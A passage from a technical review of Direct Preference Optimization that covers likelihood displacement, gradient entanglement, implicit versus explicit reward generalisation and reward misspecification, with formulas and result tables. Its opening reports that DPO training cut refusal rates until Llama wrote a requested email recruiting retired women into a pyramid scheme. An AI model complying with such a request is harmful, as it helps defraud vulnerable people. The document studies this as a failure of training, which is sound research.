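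Training on these pairs with DPO made the models refuse less. On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, with similar drops on held-out prompts. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original responses were almost identical refusals, but after training it wrote the email. This resembles the example of "No" and "Never", because training the model away from one refusal led it to stop refusing.

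Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which rewards the model for making the chosen response likely, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. The changes in the chosen responses' log-probability complicate the explanation:

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
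|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Filtering left most of Gemma's displacement and more than half of Llama's in place, yet it gave the best refusal rates of the three. The supervised term reversed displacement but improved refusal rates less. The amount of probability the chosen responses lose is therefore a poor guide to the harm, and filtering seems to have worked mainly by changing where the probability went.

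Filtering could have this effect simply because pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tend to have low scores, so it selects the pairs whose labels train the model to refuse. The dataset had about 370 training prompts, so the 5 per cent kept was about 18 pairs. Razin and colleagues did not compare these with 18 random pairs, or with pairs selected for having one refusal and one compliant answer. They did train separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers, and refusals fell in both cases. The fall is less surprising with two compliant answers, because the chosen response is itself harmful.

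The paper leaves open whether filtering by CHES would help with general instruction following, where discarding pairs also discards what a model could learn from them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied UltraFeedback pairs whose two responses had close ratings, which is a different measure from CHES. Llama-3-8B did worse after DPO on these pairs than on pairs with a wide gap in ratings. But the close pairs improved the model when training only raised the likelihood of their chosen responses, without pushing down the rejected ones.

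### Edit distance and entangled gradients

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that the researchers who blamed similar pairs measured similarity in different ways. Pal and colleagues' paper of February 2024 used edit distance, the number of changes that turn one response into the other. Their reasoning applies to two responses that differ in one token and then continue identically, such as two solutions to a sum, one with a wrong digit. DPO raises the probability of the chosen token where they differ. It also raises the probability of each later token in the chosen response and lowers it in the rejected one, even though the tokens are the same.

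The downward push is stronger than the upward push if, as Pal and colleagues assume, the model gives the shared continuation a higher probability after the right digit than after the wrong one. The push on a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability. If the next token has a probability of 0.9 after the right digit and 0.6 after the wrong one, the upward push has a strength of 0.1 and the downward push 0.4. If the contexts are similar enough for both pushes to act on the same logits, the token becomes less likely in the chosen response too.

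*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives the size of each change under the same assumptions. If only two tokens are possible at each position, and the chosen and rejected tokens start out equally likely where the responses differ, the shared token in this example loses 0.06 for every 1 that the differing token gains. Seventeen such shared tokens would outweigh the gain. If the shared token's probabilities were 0.99 and 0.98 instead, it would take 5,000, so the effect needs a continuation whose likelihood depends substantially on the earlier difference.

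They tested this by training GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short posts. When the response was only "Positive." or "Negative.", the chosen response became more likely. When both responses continued with the same words, the chosen response became less likely, and it fell further when the continuation was longer. This supports Pal and colleagues in the setting they analysed. Edit distance may have failed on UltraFeedback because the two responses in a pair usually come from different models and are probably rarely near copies of each other.

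Yuan and colleagues prove that the probability of a single chosen token rises, but their proof holds the hidden representation fixed. Their GPT-2 run shows only that the probability can also rise when the whole model is trained. Under the geometric account, whether it rises should depend on the tokens and the model, so the single-token result need not conflict with the drops in probability for "Yes" and "No" described earlier.

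Yuan and colleagues also give a more general condition. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities with respect to all the model's parameters. To a first approximation, one DPO step changes the log-probabilities by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad\Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

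where $C$ is positive. They call this gradient entanglement, because each response's change depends on the other's gradient. The margin always grows, but the individual responses can move in several ways:

| $\|g_w\|^2$ | $\|g_l\|^2$ | $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ | Chosen changes by | Rejected changes by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2C | −7C |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −C | −4C |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4C | +C |

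In practice, the rejected response often has the larger gradient, so the probabilities of both responses fall together more often than they rise together. If the rejected response is dangerous, a rise in both would be more worrying than a fall.

The CHES score is the chosen response's formula with the gradients replaced by summed hidden representations and the sign reversed. The two papers therefore propose much the same condition. The gradient version is exact for very small steps but takes a lot of computation, while CHES is approximate but quick to compute. Neither is fully reliable. In the GPT-2 experiment, the chosen responses with shared continuations became less likely although the gradient condition predicted the opposite, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The derivation of CHES relies on the same approximation and several more, so its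 best support is the percentile test.

Similar answers can also interfere in reinforcement learning. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that correct answers often gain little probability, or lose some, under Group Relative Policy Optimization. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes two attempts by a search agent that were nearly identical until the end but received opposite rewards, so training lowered the probability of nearly the same text it was reinforcing. In the paper's other case, the incorrect attempt was long and very unlikely, which fits the squeezing account better.

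### Where the lost probability goes

Similarity is better at explaining why a chosen response might lose probability than at explaining which responses gain it. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for how the probability of any other response changes, but it contains coefficients whose signs they could not predict in general. They could call displacement harmful in the refusal experiment because a judge can sort those responses into refusals and compliance.

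*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses a bag-of-words model, which is much simpler than a language model because it ignores the order of tokens. It proves that DPO moves this model's probability to sequences containing only the tokens that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. For example, if two responses about removing a wine stain were identical except that the chosen one had "blot" in two places where the rejected one had "scrub", the model would drift towards repeating "blot". Language models take account of context, so this is at most a tendency in them.

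Newer evidence suggests that part of the movement is not specific to any pair. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden representations before and after preference training and found that training had added nearly the same vector across positions, prompts, and both chosen and rejected responses. In four models whose output later collapsed, this vector alone lowered the log-probability of both responses by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 on average. Because the loss depends on this difference, it does little to stop both log-probabilities from falling.

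The vector eventually made these models repeat a single token, usually one that was originally very unlikely, whereas squeezing favours tokens that are already likely. Li and colleagues saw this collapse in 14 of 17 base models, but mainly with a loss that averages log-probabilities over tokens and has no reference model. Standard DPO also produced a shared shift, but its text stayed intact even with three times the usual training. Supervised fine-tuning produced a shared shift too, although it has no rejected responses to push down. If a shift like this contributes to displacement in DPO, removing the most similar pairs might not prevent displacement.

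## The view that the implicit reward learns tokens more than meaning

An implicit reward ranks responses less accurately than an explicit reward trained on the same pairs, and falling likelihoods alone do not explain why. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025; ICLR 2026), Razin and colleagues argue that training an explicit reward mostly affects responses with similar meanings, while the effect of training an implicit reward depends much more on which tokens the responses share. A paraphrase of a good answer has the same meaning but different tokens, so the implicit reward may misjudge it.

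### One training step, two kinds of reward

Razin and colleagues examine how a single gradient step on one training pair, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to some prompt $\bar x$. They hold the hidden representations fixed, so the step updates only the linear layer, a vector $u$, in the explicit model and only the unembeddings in the implicit model.

The explicit reward is $r(x,y)=\langle u,h_{x,y}\rangle$, where $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation of the whole prompt and response. Its gradient with respect to $u$ is just $h_{x,y}$. The training step therefore adds $\eta g\,(h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l})$ to $u$, where $g=\sigma(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w))$ is the usual weight on a pair, and the unseen response's reward changes by

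$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{explicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

The tokens of $\bar y$ matter here only through the representation they produce. If a French translation of the chosen response has nearly the same representation as the English original, their rewards rise by nearly the same amount.

For the implicit reward, consider one token $a$ of the unseen response. Let $\bar h$ be the hidden representation just before it and $q$ the model's next-token probabilities there. The gradient of $\log q(a)$ with respect to the matrix of unembeddings is $(e_a-q)\,\bar h^{\top}$, where $e_a$ has a one in the place of token $a$ and zeros elsewhere. A token $b$ of a training response, with representation $h$ and probabilities $p$, has the gradient $(e_b-p)\,h^{\top}$. The inner product of the two gradients splits into two factors, $\langle e_a-q,\,e_b-p\rangle$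 and $\langle\bar h,h\rangle$. Write $\rho$ for the factor that involves the tokens:

$$\rho=\mathbb 1[a=b]-p(a)-q(b)+\langle q,p\rangle$$

Summing over every position $k$ of the unseen response and every position $j$ of each training response gives, up to terms of order $\eta^2$,

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{implicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta g\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,j}\rho_{kj}(y_w)\,\langle\bar h_k,h^w_j\rangle-\sum_{k,j}\rho_{kj}(y_l)\,\langle\bar h_k,h^l_j\rangle\Big]$$

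The products of hidden representations resemble those in the explicit formula, but each now has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the particular tokens. The same coefficients appear in the analysis behind the CHES score, which sets them all to one, but the argument here depends on their signs.

### When a paraphrase loses reward

If the two tokens are the same, $\rho$ cannot be negative, because it equals $(1-p(a))(1-q(a))$ plus a sum of products of probabilities. An unseen response that repeats the chosen response's tokens in similar contexts therefore gains reward, as desired.

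If the tokens differ, the $1$ drops out and leaves $\langle q,p\rangle-p(a)-q(b)$. The two negative terms are large when each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place, which is typical of synonyms. Suppose a chosen response about the wine stain contains "blot" at a point where the model gives "blot" and "dab" a probability of 0.4 each and spreads the remaining 0.2 thinly over other words. A paraphrase has "dab" at a point with the same predictions. Then $\langle q,p\rangle$ is about 0.32, and the coefficients for three possible words at that point are:

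- for "blot", $1-0.4-0.4+0.32=0.52$;
- for "dab", $0-0.4-0.4+0.32=-0.48$;
- for an unlikely word such as "eat", about $0-0-0.4+0.32=-0.08$.

The synonym loses six times as much as the irrelevant word because raising one token in a softmax lowers the most likely alternatives most, and a good synonym is a likely alternative. The rejected response's terms have the opposite sign, so by the same reasoning a paraphrase of the rejected response can gain.

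Whether a paraphrase loses reward overall depends on the sum over all positions. Any two English responses share many common words, and these push the paraphrase's reward up. In an earlier paper, Razin and colleagues found that most of the coefficients between chosen and rejected responses were positive in their data, so the harmful terms may well be a minority. The formula shows that a paraphrase can lose reward, but not how often this happens.

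### Why unseen tokens stay tied

In a simplified setting, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward learns nothing about new tokens. They keep the hidden representations fixed and assume that both kinds of model can fit the training pairs perfectly. Every response is a single token, and none of the test responses appears as a response in the training data.

With one-token responses, the margin depends only on the two tokens' logits. Write $U_a(t)$ for token $a$'s unembedding after $t$ steps of training, and start from the reference model. The margin between any two tokens $a$ and $b$ on a prompt with representation $h_x$ is then

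$$\hat r(x,a)-\hat r(x,b)=\beta\,\big\langle U_a(t)-U_b(t),\,h_x\big\rangle-\beta\,\big\langle U_a(0)-U_b(0),\,h_x\big\rangle$$

The training loss is made up of such margins, but only for tokens that occur as chosen or rejected responses. The unembedding of any other token gets zero gradient and never changes. If neither $a$ nor $b$ occurs as a response in training, then $U_a(t)=U_a(0)$ and $U_b(t)=U_b(0)$, so the margin is zero. Ranking accuracy counts a tie as half correct, so the implicit reward scores 50 per cent on such pairs after any amount of training, however informative the hidden representations are.

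The probabilities of new tokens still change, but all by the same factor. The table shows one step on a prompt where the chosen answer is "Sure" and the rejected one is "Never". The hidden representations are invented, with a first coordinate that runs from disagreement to agreement. Changes in the implicit reward are multiples of $\eta g\beta^2\|h_x\|^2$ and changes in the explicit reward are multiples of $\eta g$, so values can be compared only within a column.

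| Answer | Probability | Change in implicit reward | Representation of finished answer | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure (chosen) | 0.4 | +0.7 | (1, 1) | +2.0 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.1 | −1.3 | (−1, 1) | −2.0 |
| Certainly (unseen) | 0.3 | −0.3 | (0.9, 1) | +1.8 |
| Nope (unseen) | 0.2 | −0.3 | (−0.8, 1) | −1.6 |

"Certainly" means the same as the chosen answer, but its implicit reward falls by exactly as much as that of "Nope". The explicit reward separates the two correctly.

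The explicit reward ranks "Certainly" correctly only because the representations put it near "Sure". The theorem states this condition precisely using a max-margin separator $u^*$, the shortest vector for which $\langle u^*,\,h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\rangle\ge 1$ on every training pair. With a small enough learning rate, the direction of the linear layer converges to that of $u^*$, and after some point in training the explicit reward correctly ranks every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly. If the representations put "Certainly" near "Never" instead, the explicit reward would rank it wrongly, which is worse than a tie. The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on the pretrained language model having representations that already reflect meaning.

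### New questions with familiar answers

A theorem with similar assumptions reaches a much more cheerful conclusion. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, also fix the hidden representations and begin with one-token responses, and they prove that DPO's implicit reward can rank responses to new prompts correctly with high probability. In their analysis, each training pair $i$ changes the margin on a new pair in proportion to

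$$(\tilde e_w-\tilde e_l)^{\top}(e_{w,i}-e_{l,i})\;\cdot\;\langle h_{\tilde x},h_{x_i}\rangle$$

where the vectors $e$ mark the chosen and rejected tokens as before and the tilde marks the new pair. The second factor measures how similar the two prompts are. The first, which Im and Li call preference sharing, is 2 when both pairs have the same chosen and the same rejected token. It is 0 when all four tokens are different.

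Razin and colleagues' theorem covers the case where the first factor is always 0. Im and Li's guarantee covers the opposite case, because they assume that prompts fall into clusters and that every prompt in a cluster has the same chosen and the same rejected response. Suppose training teaches a model to answer "blot" rather than "scrub" for wine on wool. Under these assumptions, the model may well also learn to prefer "blot" for ink on leather, but it will not learn whether "dab" is better than "rub".

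The guarantee is mainly qualitative. With $K$ pairs of clusters and $Q$ training examples per cluster, the simpler of Im and Li's two upper bounds on the error is $2KQ^2e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$. Even with one pair of clusters, this falls below 1 only when each cluster has about six billion examples. Their experiments are better evidence for the general picture. They trained all the parameters of Llama-2-7B to answer yes or no to statements reflecting 1 to 16 different personality traits and opinions. Margins grew on both training statements and new ones, and grew more slowly when there were more traits, as the theory predicts.

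Im and Li do not extend the guarantee to longer responses, but they break the change in reward for a longer response into terms for shared tokens, token probabilities, and the overlap between the model's predictions. The same factors appear in $\rho$. They also warn that a model's behaviour on a new example may not be meaningful if the training set represents that example poorly.

### Agreement in other words

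To test the theory on language models, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that express agreement and four that express disagreement. They took statements about agreeableness from the Persona dataset, a collection of statements for testing how language models behave, and trained rewards to prefer agreement on 80 of them. They then tested the rewards on those 80 statements and on 40 new ones, with both the original answers and reworded ones. They used four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained every parameter, so the hidden representations could change.

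| Answers | Statements | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Reworded | Training | 2.2% | 100% |
| Reworded | New | 1.9% | 100% |

The first row fits Im and Li's result, since the prompts are new and the answers are familiar. The results in the other two rows are worse than the theorem about unseen tokens predicts. A reward that had learned nothing about the new wording would score 50 per cent, but this one almost always ranked disagreement higher.

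The wording of the answers may explain why. Half of the original disagreeing answers begin with "My judgement", and all the reworded agreeing answers begin with "My response". Training lowered the probability of starting an answer with "My", so the reworded agreeing answers probably lost reward at their first word. The reworded disagreeing answers begin with "I", and no training answer does. This is still the kind of failure the theory describes, because the shared word did not mislead the explicit reward. But it makes the 2 per cent figure specific to these sentences, and different paraphrases could have produced a much higher one.

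### Chat and mathematics

The larger experiments used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained each model as both an implicit and an explicit reward, once on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and once on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. To create the token-level shift in chat, they used GPT-4.1 to reword all the responses in the UltraFeedback test set or translate them into French or Spanish. They checked 40 of the reworded responses by hand and found that 39 kept their meaning. For models trained on RewardMATH, they used the mathematics problems in *RewardBench* as the token-level shift. The figures below are ranking accuracies in per cent, averaged over models, test sets and three training runs.

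| Training data | Test data | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 60.2 | 66.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 51.5 | 98.8 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 51.7 | 50.5 |

The explicit reward outperformed the implicit reward under both token-level shifts, by 6 points in chat and 47 in mathematics. Under domain shift it had no advantage, and after training on UltraFeedback it was 10 points behind. Razin and colleagues had expected the explicit reward's advantage to disappear under domain shift, but their theory does not predict that the implicit reward should do better.

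Averages hide a good deal here, so the next table gives the individual test sets.

| Test set | Implicit, after UltraFeedback | Explicit, after UltraFeedback | Implicit, after RewardMATH | Explicit, after RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 64.6 | 75.2 | 47.5 | 48.7 |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 57.9 | 68.7 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 61.6 | 64.5 | 47.5 | 48.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 61.2 | 66.2 | 46.2 | 48.5 |
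| RewardMATH | 59.3 | 59.4 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| *RewardBench* mathematics | 73.7 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 98.8 |
| *RewardBench* code | 83.0 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 60.4 |

The chat results support the theory less clearly than the win rates suggest. Rewording the responses lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 6.7 points for the implicit reward and 6.5 for the explicit one. The implicit reward did lose a larger share of its lead over chance (50 per cent), almost half compared with a quarter for the explicit reward. Translation changes far more tokens than rewording does, so under the theory it should hurt the implicit reward most, but it lowered the implicit reward's accuracy by about 3 points and the explicit reward's by 9 to 11. The explicit reward stayed ahead after translation because it had started so far ahead.

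The initial 10.6-point lead on ordinary test responses is the largest difference in the chat experiment apart from those on *RewardBench* mathematics and the reworded set. Razin and colleagues attribute it to the same cause, arguing that new responses from the same dataset resemble the training responses in meaning but differ in wording. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any new response then counts as a token-level shift to some degree.

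The mathematics result is the most dramatic in the paper and also the hardest to interpret. After training on mathematics, the implicit reward was at chance on *RewardBench*'s mathematics pairs, but after training on chat it ranked 73.7 per cent of the same pairs correctly. The explicit reward was at chance after training on chat and nearly perfect after training on mathematics, which is suspicious for models of this size. It may have learned what a correct solution looks like, or its representations may capture some feature of style that correct solutions in both datasets share. The test is also less clean than one that translates the same responses, because the two datasets contain different problems.

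The implicit reward did best on code, where it led the explicit reward by 8 points after chat training and 14 after training on mathematics. A possible reason is that the two programs in a pair are often nearly identical, since the gap between their rewards, relative to the overall spread of rewards, was much smaller than in any other test set. An explicit reward has to separate the programs by their final hidden representations, which may be almost the same. An implicit reward adds up a term for every token, so one wrong symbol directly affects the total. Sensitivity to tokens would then be an advantage in code, but the experiments did not test this explanation. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards sometimes generalise better.

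Each test set has only 200 pairs, so the sampling error on an accuracy of 65 per cent is about 3 points. Averaging over models does not remove this error because all the models ranked the same pairs. The 2.9-point gap in French could be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain the gaps on ordinary and reworded UltraFeedback responses.

### Ruling out other differences

Two other differences between the rewards could explain the gap. The implicit reward also depends on the representations of unfinished responses, which may be misleading about the whole response, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Razin and colleagues tested both differences with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the chat data. They trained an explicit reward on the average of the representations along the response, and an implicit reward that used the model's log-probability without subtracting the reference model's.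 Each behaved much like the standard version of its kind, so neither difference seems to cause the gap. This evidence is good but not conclusive, since it comes from one language model, and they note that intermediate representations could still matter when the last word reverses a response's meaning.

The result on the reference model does not contradict *RM-Bench*, where removing the reference model lowered accuracy. *RM-Bench* removed it only when scoring models that had been trained with one. Here the model was also trained without one, so it could adapt.

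A third kind of reward model may give the best evidence for the role of tokens. The language model is given a prompt and a response and is asked whether the answer is correct, and the probability of "Yes" is the reward. Like the implicit reward, this score depends on an unembedding, but always that of "Yes" rather than those of the response's tokens. After training on UltraFeedback, the model ranked 71.4 per cent of ordinary test pairs and 66.6 per cent of reworded and translated ones correctly, both close to the explicit reward's results. After training on RewardMATH, it reached 91.8 per cent on *RewardBench*'s mathematics, where the implicit reward was at chance. Good generalisation therefore does not require a special linear layer. It seems to be enough that the score does not depend directly on the probabilities of the response's tokens. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because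 this model was trained with a different loss.

The paper also argues against the idea that implicit rewards do worse because producing a good answer is harder than recognising one.

### What happens when representations move

The theory's main assumption is that hidden representations stay fixed, but they change during DPO training. Razin and colleagues reply that letting them change only adds terms to the two formulas, and that their experiments, which trained all parameters, matched the theory's predictions. The extra terms evidently do not cancel the effect of the coefficients.

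Changes to the hidden representation can completely change the result for unseen tokens. When a training step moves the representation by $\Delta h$, the logit of every token $a$ changes by $\langle U_a,\Delta h\rangle$, including tokens that never occur in training. If unembeddings of related words point in similar directions, some of what the model learns about "Yes" carries over to words like it. In the group's own one-token experiments from 2024, lower-case "yes" gained probability although it had never been a response, whereas the theorem would have left it tied with every other unseen token.

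Other evidence suggests that implicit rewards learn some meaning that carries over to new wordings. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the average implicit reward ranked rewordings of the training responses in the right order. In the experiment on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was trained on English responses, but it still ranked 57.9 per cent of reworded pairs and over 61 per cent of pairs translated into French and Spanish correctly. A reward that depended only on matching tokens could hardly have done this well on the translations. It is defensible to say that an implicit reward depends on tokens more than an explicit one does, and that in ordinary chat data the difference is one of degree.

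### Disagreement with the 2024 comparison

Razin and colleagues say their theory explains the gap that Lin and colleagues measured in 2024, and Yong Lin worked on both papers. However, the two papers' results are almost opposite. Lin and colleagues found that the explicit reward did better on unfamiliar data, with no average difference on familiar data. Razin and colleagues found that the explicit reward did much better on familiar chat data, but the implicit reward did better on unfamiliar subjects.

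Both groups trained on UltraFeedback, so the choice of dataset is unlikely to explain the later paper's lead of 10.6 points on familiar data. But training differed in several respects:

| | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 1 explicit, 2 implicit | 5 for both |
| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-6}$ explicit, $10^{-6}$ implicit | $10^{-6}$ for both |
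| $\beta$ | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| How they chose the settings | A separate search for each reward | Common settings that fit the training pairs equally well |

Razin and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with higher and lower learning rates and values of $\beta$ and found the same pattern, so those settings alone probably do not explain the disagreement. The amount of data is a more likely explanation. They trained their models on 2,000 pairs, five times each, and by the end the models ranked over 99 per cent of those pairs correctly, which is close to memorising them. If the implicit reward learns largely token by token, a small training set should put it at a disadvantage, because many words and contexts are missing, and that disadvantage should shrink as the data grow. Varying only the number of pairs would test the theory directly, but neither paper did this.

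The disagreement about unfamiliar data comes partly from what each group counted as unfamiliar. Lin and colleagues left code and reasoning for later work. Their test with new answers to UltraFeedback prompts comes close to a token-level shift, and the explicit reward did better there, as the theory predicts. But it also did better when they moved from Reddit to news summaries, which changes the subject matter. In the later paper, the implicit reward's advantage comes entirely from the mathematics and code in *RewardBench*, and the two rewards tied on RewardMATH. Implicit rewards also did better on *RM-Bench*, which includes mathematics and code. The results are easier to reconcile if the implicit reward's advantage is specific to mathematics and code pairs and doesn't extend to domain shift in general.

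## The view that the model cannot express the true reward

DPO could go wrong even with unlimited comparisons and an optimiser that always found the lowest possible loss. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so most reward functions do not match any setting of its parameters. If the true reward is one of these, DPO can only learn a different reward function. Statisticians call this misspecification, and Gopalan and colleagues argue that it affects DPO in every real language model.

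### The nearest reward that the model can express

The true rewards of all responses to all prompts form a vector with $m$ entries. Each setting of the model's $d$ parameters gives a vector of implicit rewards, also with $m$ entries. The vectors that the model can produce form a surface $\mathcal R$ of at most $d$ dimensions in an $m$-dimensional space.

Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the data contain $n_{x,y,y'}$ comparisons of responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the minimum of the expected DPO loss is

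$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{x,y,y'}n_{x,y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big)$$

Each KL term is zero when the model predicts the correct share of votes for that pair. If the true reward lies on the surface, every term can be zero at once, so it doesn't matter how often people compared each pair. Otherwise, the model must get some pairs wrong, and it fits the pairs that people compared most often at the expense of the others.

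### Three responses and one parameter

The example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so response 2 is the best. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta=0$, so all three responses are equally likely and the expected reward is 1.

The implicit reward is $(\alpha,-\alpha,0)$ plus a constant shared by all three responses, where $\alpha=\beta\theta$. Response 3's implicit reward is therefore always halfway between those of the other two. Under the true reward, response 3 is worse than both, so no value of $\alpha$ matches the true reward.

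Suppose that almost all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Response 1 wins 73 per cent of them because its true reward is one point higher, and the model matches this share when $\alpha=1$. The implicit reward is then close to $(1,-1,0)$, which ranks the best response last. With $\beta=10$, the parameter is 0.1 and the three probabilities are 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. The expected reward falls from 1 to 0.968.

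Other mixtures of comparisons give other results:

| Comparisons in the data | $\alpha$ | Response ranked first | Expected reward, $\beta=10$ | Expected reward, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all 1 against 3 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 50 of 1 against 3, 5 of each other pair | 0.40 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 2 | 1.01 | 1.17 |
| Almost all 1 against 2 | −0.50 | 2 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
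| Almost all 2 against 3 | −2.00 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.75 |

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero at $\alpha=0$ gives the threshold at which the ranking changes. The model ranks response 1 above response 2 whenever $n_{13}$ exceeds $2n_{12}+1.65\,n_{23}$. In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk on this work, Gopalan (2025) points out that such failures are hard to anticipate because they depend on the preference data.

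More data would not help, because multiplying every count by a million leaves the minimum where it was. A better optimiser would only find that minimum more precisely. The data also satisfy the coverage condition of Song and colleagues, since each response has a reference probability of one third and no policy can give it more than three times that. The comparisons also cover the model's single feature, which has the values 1, −1 and 0. Shared features helped DPO find the best unlabelled response in Song and colleagues' simulation, but here the only feature cannot describe the true reward, so extrapolating from it gives the wrong answer.

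The failure is also worse than likelihood displacement because probability moves from response 2 to the inferior response 1, even though response 2 wins most of its comparisons.

### Extra variables to absorb the mismatch

Two-stage RLHF does not fail in this example if its reward model has learned the values 1, 2 and 0. The policy still has one parameter, but RLHF optimizes $\theta$ for the true reward instead of fitting $\theta$ to reproduce it.

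Many different rewards lead to the same choice of $\theta$. Increasing $\theta$ slightly from zero moves probability from response 2 to response 1 and leaves response 3 almost unchanged. Adding the same bonus to responses 1 and 2 therefore gives no reason to move $\theta$ in either direction. The true reward splits into a part that the model can express and a bonus of this kind:

$$(1,\,2,\,0)=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12,\,0\right)+\left(\tfrac32,\,\tfrac32,\,0\right)$$

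AuxDPO, the method that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds variables to the DPO loss to hold the second part. The loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)+\delta(x,y_w)-\delta(x,y_l)\big)$$

and the variables $\delta$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{x,y}\rho(x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)=0$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the frequency of the prompt. This constraint allows only adjustments that would not change the best small step for the policy. In the example it reduces to $\delta_1=\delta_2$. AuxDPO can then match every pair's vote share exactly, so it finds $\alpha=-\tfrac12$ whatever the counts.

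In a simulation with $\beta=1$, AuxDPO reached $\theta=-0.50$ and an expected reward of 1.20, whether the pairs had equal or unequal numbers of comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues also tried IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and DPOP, which adds a penalty to keep chosen responses likely. With 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of each remaining pair, both methods stopped at $\theta=0.10$, a smaller error than DPO's but in the same direction.

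### Tests of AuxDPO on language models

The main experiments used MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with ten possible answers each, and RewardBench 2, a successor to *RewardBench*. In the in-domain tests, the models trained on 80 per cent of a benchmark and were tested on the rest. In the out-of-domain tests, they trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, which was 25.37 per cent before preference training.

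| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (in-domain) | 46.60 | 47.17 | 48.25 | 51.95 |
| UltraFeedback (out-of-domain) | 27.06 | 31.73 | 32.64 | 39.26 |

Gopalan and colleagues also measured how often each model ranked the better response first, and report the percentage change from the starting model:

| Model | Test set and setting | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
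|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU-Pro, in-domain | 39.58 | 43.75 | 44.21 | 45.83 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU-Pro, out-of-domain | 6.25 | 14.58 | 4.16 | 12.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RewardBench 2, in-domain | 77.21 | 69.72 | 71.21 | 86.37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RewardBench 2, out-of-domain | 14.11 | 20.42 | 18.76 | 43.27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU-Pro, in-domain | 53.12 | 47.48 | 56.67 | 61.78 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU-Pro, out-of-domain | 11.34 | 15.56 | 17.78 | 22.22 |
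| Qwen3-0.6B | RewardBench 2, in-domain | 55.10 | 53.06 | 51.02 | 65.31 |
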